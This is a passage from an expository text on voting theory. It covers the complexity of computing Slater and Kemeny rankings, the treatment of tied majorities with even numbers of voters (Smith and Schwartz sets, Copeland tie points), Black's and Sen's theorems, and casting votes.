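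Madarasi proves that this limit is exact. For a fixed number of voters q, if every majority must have at least s voters, the problem is easy when 3s is greater than 2q, and Kemeny's rule is NP-hard otherwise. When s is more than half of q, the hardness result holds even if every majority has exactly s voters. All margins are then equal, so the result applies to Slater orders too. With five voters, the problem is hard if majorities of 3 to 2 are allowed and easy if every majority is at least 4 to 1. With 100 voters, it is hard for s = 66 and easy for s = 67.

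### Finding Slater orders in practice

Computing the levels of the transitive closure first makes the search smaller, because every Slater order keeps the levels in order and each level can be solved separately. In the example, this removes e from the search.

The next step is to look for groups of similar alternatives. Conitzer showed that some Slater order keeps each group together, and Peters sketches a proof. Take any ranking and divide the alternatives into groups of similar ones, treating an alternative with no partner as its own group. Pick one member of each group at random, put the groups in the order of the chosen members, and keep the original order within each group. The chance that two groups end up in the wrong order equals the share of pairs between them that the original ranking had in the wrong order. On average, the new ranking therefore has as many reversals as the old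 one, so at least one choice of members does no worse.

If the original ranking is a Slater order, no choice can do better than the average, so every choice gives a Slater order. Picking the top alternative from its own group also keeps it on top. Every Slater winner therefore heads some Slater order that keeps all the groups together, a lemma that Lampis proves in another way.

If 20 alternatives form five groups of four, grouping reduces the search from about a million sets to 112, with 32 for the groups and 16 for the members of each group. Grouping also reduces Madarasi's electorate with 61,460 alternatives to 70 units. But many tournaments have no such groups, and changing one result can break a group up.

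For what remains, a general solver can find the strict ranking with the fewest reversals, using the inequalities of Bowman and Colantoni. Fifty alternatives give 1,225 variables and 39,200 inequalities. The solver first allows the variables to be fractions between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on the number of reversals. If the solution contains fractions, the solver then divides the problem into cases.

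Methods for computing Kemeny's rule also work for Slater's rule, which is the case in which all margins are equal. In *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings*, Xia and Zheng (2020) mention Alnur Ali and Marina Meilă's comparison of 104 such algorithms, and list efficient methods that come as close as one likes to the fewest reversals. These methods are useful for long lists, but they may put the wrong alternative on top.

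Hardness proofs rely on specially built cases, so Xia and Zheng studied whether Slater orders are still hard to find when ballots are partly random. In their models, an adversary picks each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and the voter's ballot is then drawn from that distribution. For a large class of such models, they proved that no method for finding Slater orders runs efficiently on average against every adversary, unless efficient randomized methods can solve all of NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

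For Kemeny's rule, however, they show that a known method is fast with high probability if the voters' rankings vary randomly, and only slightly, around central rankings that are close together. We can't conclude much from either result about a typical committee, because no adversary has chosen its members' opinions.

Computational difficulty also affects whether people can check a result. Any candidate can verify a Copeland score by counting. A ranking with fewer reversals is enough to refute a claimed Slater order, but showing that no such ranking exists can be much harder. Cycles that share no pairwise result sometimes provide a short proof, as in the example with seven alternatives. Madarasi's results imply that even with three voters, short proofs cannot exist in every case unless every "no" answer to an NP question also has a short proof, which most computer scientists doubt.

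## What changes when the number of voters is even

With an even number of voters, two alternatives can tie. To see the effect of ties, suppose we add a fourth voter with the ranking d c b a e to the running example.

| Pair | Three voters | Four voters |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a beats b, 2–1 | tie, 2–2 |
| a, c | a beats c, 2–1 | tie, 2–2 |
| a, d | d beats a, 2–1 | d beats a, 3–1 |
| b, c | b beats c, 3–0 | b beats c, 3–1 |
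| b, d | b beats d, 2–1 | tie, 2–2 |
| c, d | c beats d, 2–1 | tie, 2–2 |

All four voters rank e last, so e still loses to everyone. Voter 4 turns every 2–1 majority that she opposes into a tie. No cycle remains, because each old cycle contained at least two of these majorities. The majority relation is still not a weak order, since a ties with b and b ties with d, but d beats a.

### Six rankings without a reversal

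Without cycles, a strict ranking can follow every majority. It only has to put b above c, d above a, and e last, and six rankings do so:

b c d a e,  b d c a e,  b d a c e,  d a b c e,  d b a c e,  d b c a e.

Slater's rule returns all six, so b and d are the Slater winners.

The weak-majority constraint restricts only the pairs that have a winner. All six rankings satisfy it without ranking any alternatives equally, so there is no longer a unique weak order that satisfies it with the fewest ties. The group can restore uniqueness by also requiring that alternatives with tied votes be ranked equally. Each tied vote then counts as a link in both directions, and the transitive closure of the resulting relation is the unique finest weak order. In the example, it ranks a, b, c and d equally, above e. But this ranks b and c equally even though b beats c by 3 to 1 and no majority cycle connects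 them.

There may also be no majority chain, as in this example, where a and c beat only e and cannot both be directly above it. Fourteen rankings still satisfy the adjacent form of the constraint. One of them is a b d c e, which ranks a above d even though d beats a. Swapping neighbours does not reveal this reversal, because a ties with b and b ties with d. The Condorcet set contains only the six rankings above, so its equivalence with the adjacent form also depends on there being no ties.

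### The Smith set and the Schwartz set

With ties, the top cycle splits into two different sets, depending on whether a tie counts as a link between the tied alternatives.

The *Smith set* is the smallest set whose members all beat every outsider, which is the usual definition of the top cycle. In the four-voter example it is {a, b, c, d}. {b, d} does not qualify because b only ties with a. The Smith set is also the top level of the closure that counts ties as links in both directions.

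A nonempty set of alternatives is undominated if no alternative outside it beats any of its members. The *Schwartz set* is the union of all undominated sets that contain no smaller undominated set. In the example, no alternative beats b or d, so {b} and {d} are undominated and the Schwartz set is {b, d}. Equivalently, x belongs to the Schwartz set if every alternative that reaches x by a path of majority wins, not counting ties, can also be reached from x by such a path. The Schwartz set is always a subset of the Smith set.

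The Schwartz set looks better here, since it leaves out a and c, each of which loses to a winner. However, Brandt and Lederer set it aside because it violates mild conditions of consistency and strategyproofness. Four voters are enough to show both problems. Suppose their rankings are x y z, x z y, z x y and y z x. Then x beats y by 3 to 1 and the other two pairs tie, so the Schwartz set is {x, z}. If the second voter reports x y z instead, y beats z. Now x reaches z through y, and the Schwartz set shrinks to {x}, which this voter prefers. If y then withdraws, x and z tie and both win again, so whether z wins depends on the presence of y, which does not win itself. The Smith set is {x, y, z} for both sets of ballots.

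Holliday and Pacuit object to the Schwartz set for another reason. Suppose three alternatives form a cycle, and a fourth beats one of them and ties with the other two. The fourth reaches all three, and none of them reaches it, so it is the only member of the Schwartz set. They think it should not exclude the two alternatives it only ties with.

Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein (2014), in *Extending Tournament Solutions*, propose a general way of adapting rules to ties. Their *conservative extension* returns every alternative that wins under the original rule for at least one way of turning each tie into a win for one side. For the top cycle, this gives exactly the Smith set. They prove that the extension keeps many properties of the original rule. For example, if a winner under the original rule always still wins after one of its losses becomes a win, then a winner under the extension still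 wins after one of its losses or ties becomes a win. They see this as a justification for studying rules only on tournaments.

Other extensions can lose such properties. When no pair ties, the uncovered set is immune to clones. With ties, several definitions of "covers" are no longer equivalent, and Berker and colleagues point out that Fishburn's version is not immune.

The conservative extension returns large sets, as Brandt and colleagues acknowledge. The four ties in the example can be broken in 16 ways, one of which restores the original three-voter tournament. Each of a, b, c and d is a Copeland winner in some of these cases and a Slater winner in some, so the extensions of both rules return all four and exclude only e, as the Smith set does.

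### How many points for a tie

The Copeland rule needs a value for a tie. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) gives one point for a win and α points to each side for a tie, where α lies between 0 and 1. Llull gave each side a full point for a tie. Most modern authors give half a point, and some give none.

If each tie earns half a point, the scores in the four-voter example are 2 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c, 3 for d and 0 for e. The Copeland ranking puts b and d first, a and c next, and e last, and it reverses no majority. Any other value of α gives the same ranking, because a, b, c and d each tie with exactly two others.

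In general the value matters. Suppose four voters rank four alternatives as follows:

- voter 1: Q P R S
- voter 2: Q P S R
- voter 3: P R S Q
- voter 4: S R Q P

P beats R and S, Q beats P, and the other three pairs tie. P has two wins and a loss, for 2 points. Q has one win and two ties, for 1 + 2α. R and S have 2α each.

| Points for a tie | P | Q | R and S | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | P |
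| ½ | 2 | 2 | 1 | P, Q |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Q |

P wins alone for every α below one half, and Q for every α above it.

There are good reasons to choose one half. The score is then equivalent to wins minus losses, which is how Holliday and Pacuit define it. With w wins, l losses and t ties among m alternatives, w + l + t = m − 1, so

$$w + \frac{t}{2} = \frac{(w - l) + (m - 1)}{2}.$$

The least-squares argument for the Copeland rule also leads to wins minus losses if a tie counts as 0. Brandt and colleagues call this version arguably the most natural and note that Henriet's axioms single it out.

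They also prove that one half is a threshold for α. If α is at least one half, every Copeland winner would also win under some way of settling the ties, but this can fail for smaller values. For example, suppose K beats L, M and N both beat K, and all other pairs tie. If ties earn no points (α = 0), K, M and N win with one point each. However the ties are settled, the six contests produce six wins for four alternatives, so at least one alternative has two or more. K always has exactly one, so it cannot win.

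The value of α also affects how hard it is to compute whether an election can be rigged. Suppose an organizer knows all the ballots and can add any number of candidates from a given pool. Faliszewski and colleagues show that deciding whether the organizer can make their preferred candidate win takes polynomial time if α is 0 or 1, and is NP-hard for every rational value in between.

### Which sets of winners are possible

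With an odd number of voters, the top cycle never has exactly two members, since one of the two would be a Condorcet winner. Kelly (2017) shows in *Range results for some social choice correspondences* that every other size is possible with at least three voters.

With an even number of voters, every nonempty set can be the top cycle in the sense of the Smith set. In Kelly's construction, two voters rank the chosen set on top in opposite orders and the remaining alternatives below it in the same order. All other voters come in pairs with opposite rankings, which cancel out. For example, the ballots a b c d e and b a c d e give the top cycle {a, b}.

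An odd number of voters also restricts the number of Copeland winners. Kelly proves that m alternatives cannot all win if m is even, and that exactly m − 1 of them cannot win if m is odd. These are the only restrictions for odd electorates of at least three voters. For example, exactly four of five alternatives cannot win, because the pairwise contests produce ten wins in total. If four winners had two wins each, the fifth alternative would also have two and would win too. If they had three each, the total would be at least twelve. With an even number of voters, any number of winners is possible. For example, the two ballots a b c d e and d c b a e make a, b, c and d the Copeland winners.

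### Black's theorem and Sen's theorem

Two classical theorems give conditions under which majority voting produces a ranking, and both assume an odd number of voters. The older one concerns alternatives that lie on a line, such as tax rates or political positions from left to right. Preferences are *single-peaked* if each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. Fishburn's *The Theory of Social Choice* (1973) traces the analysis of such preferences back at least to Galton in 1907. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that **if an odd number of voters have single-peaked strict preferences on the same line, the majority relation is transitive.** The median voter's favourite is then the Condorcet winner.

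Amartya Sen generalized this result in 1966. Preferences are *value-restricted* if, in every set of three alternatives, there is one that no voter ranks first among the three, or one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks third. Single-peaked preferences qualify, because no voter ranks the alternative in the middle of the line third. Sen proved that **if an odd number of voters have value-restricted strict preferences, the majority relation is transitive.**

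The proof uses the fact that any two majorities share a voter. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Some voter belongs to the first two majorities and ranks x above y above z. Another belongs to the last two and ranks y above z above x, and a third belongs to the first and last and ranks z above x above y. Each alternative comes first, second and third once each in these rankings, so the preferences are not value-restricted. Value restriction therefore rules out three-cycles, and a tournament without three-cycles is transitive.

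Most of this argument also holds with an even number of voters. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, but x only ties with z. Then half the voters rank z above x, and that half shares at least one voter with each of the two majorities. The same three rankings must therefore occur, and value restriction rules that out. So under value restriction, if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z, whatever the number of voters. At least one alternative therefore loses to no other.

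When preferences are single-peaked, we can find the unbeaten alternatives by listing the voters' favourites from left to right and looking at the two in the middle. If they are the same alternative, it is the Condorcet winner. If not, the unbeaten alternatives are these two and everything between them on the line.

However, ties need not be transitive. The running example shows this when only a, b and c are available. Voters 1 and 3 rank them a b c, voter 2 ranks them b c a, and voter 4 ranks them c b a. These preferences are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, but a ties with both b and c, while b beats c by 3 to 1. No weak order matches these results, because if a weak order puts a level with both b and c, it also puts b and c level with each other.

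The same can happen with value-restricted preferences that are not single-peaked on any line. Suppose two voters rank y x z, one ranks z x y, and one ranks z y x. No voter ranks x first, so the preferences are value-restricted. Each alternative is last for some voter, so the preferences are not single-peaked. Alternative z ties with both x and y, while y beats x by 3 to 1.

### The relation closest to the voters

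With an odd number of voters, the majority relation is the only relation closest to the voters' preferences. What happens with an even number is easier to see if we treat a relation as a set of statements of the form "x is at least as good as y", as Bhattacharya and Gravel do.

The closest relations include every statement that more than half the voters accept and no statement that fewer than half accept. With an even number of voters, exactly half may accept a statement, and the total distance is then the same whether or not the relation includes it.

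In the four-voter example, each of the four tied pairs gives two such statements, for example "a is at least as good as b" and "b is at least as good as a". The group can include or omit any of the eight statements, so 256 relations are equally close to the voters. Of these, 81 compare every pair, 16 do so without ties, and six are strict rankings, the same six that reverse no majority. If half the voters had one ranking and the other half its reverse, every relation would be equally close, so the group could not use closeness to choose among them.

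### Large electorates

Brandt and colleagues call the assumption that no pair ties "rather artificial", particularly for small groups. The usual defence is that ties are rare in large electorates. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two alternatives, independently of the others, the chance that the pair ties is as follows.

| Voters | Chance that a given pair ties | Expected number of ties among ten pairs |
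|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 3.75 |
| 10 | 24.6% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 8.0% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.008 |

The four ties in the example are thus about the number expected from four random ballots. Even with 100 voters and five alternatives, ties are common enough that a rule needs a way to handle them. They are much rarer when most voters prefer the same alternative.

Holliday and Pacuit note that the proportion of profiles with a tied pair approaches zero as the number of voters grows. When no pair is tied, the Smith and Schwartz sets coincide. The defence therefore works for public elections, where it hardly matters whether the number of voters is odd or even, but not for a board of six.

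### A casting vote

A small group can give one member a casting vote. If she settles every tie by her own ranking, the effect is the same as adding a fifth voter with that ranking. The extra voter cannot overturn any majority, since every majority has a margin of at least 2 votes. All the results for odd electorates then apply again. In the example, the outcome depends on who has the casting vote.

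| Casting vote | Majority relation |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | The original tournament, with its cycles |
| Voter 2 | The ranking b c d a e |
| Voter 3 | The ranking d a b c e |
| Voter 4 | The ranking d b c a e |

A casting vote can create a cycle that the majorities alone do not contain. It also treats voters unequally, which violates one of the conditions in May's theorem. A group that accepts this for a single yes/no question may be less willing to let one member settle four of the ten comparisons.

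A lottery treats everyone alike, and Brandt and Lederer mention that some American states use one to decide tied elections. But tossing a coin for each tied pair works badly here, because only six of the 16 possible outcomes are rankings, so the chance of creating a cycle is 62.5%. Applying a rule that allows for ties and then holding the lottery among its winners is safer.

### Voters who are indifferent

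Suppose a fifth voter, who is indifferent among a, b and c, joins the four in the example. The number of voters is now odd, but the results among these three alternatives stay the same, so a still ties with both b and c. Sen's theorem allows voters to be indifferent, but for each set of three alternatives it requires an odd number of voters who are not indifferent among all three, and here there are four.

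Indifference can also make majority comparison differ from the relation closest to the voters' preferences, though the two otherwise agree. Suppose one of three voters prefers x to y and the other two are indifferent. Majority comparison ranks x above y by 1 to 0, but the closest relation makes them tie, because two of the three voters accept that y is at least as good as x. Bhattacharya and Gravel's theorem still gives a unique closest relation for an odd number of voters, but majority comparison does not always produce it.

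We also cannot assume that an indifferent voter has a weak order. Fishburn recalls Duncan Luce's example of someone who cannot tell a cup of coffee from one with a single extra grain of sugar, but can tell when there are many extra grains. In a long series of cups, each with one more grain than the last, this person is indifferent between each cup and the next but not between the first and the last. If this person is the only voter, the number of voters is odd, but the majority relation is not a weak order.
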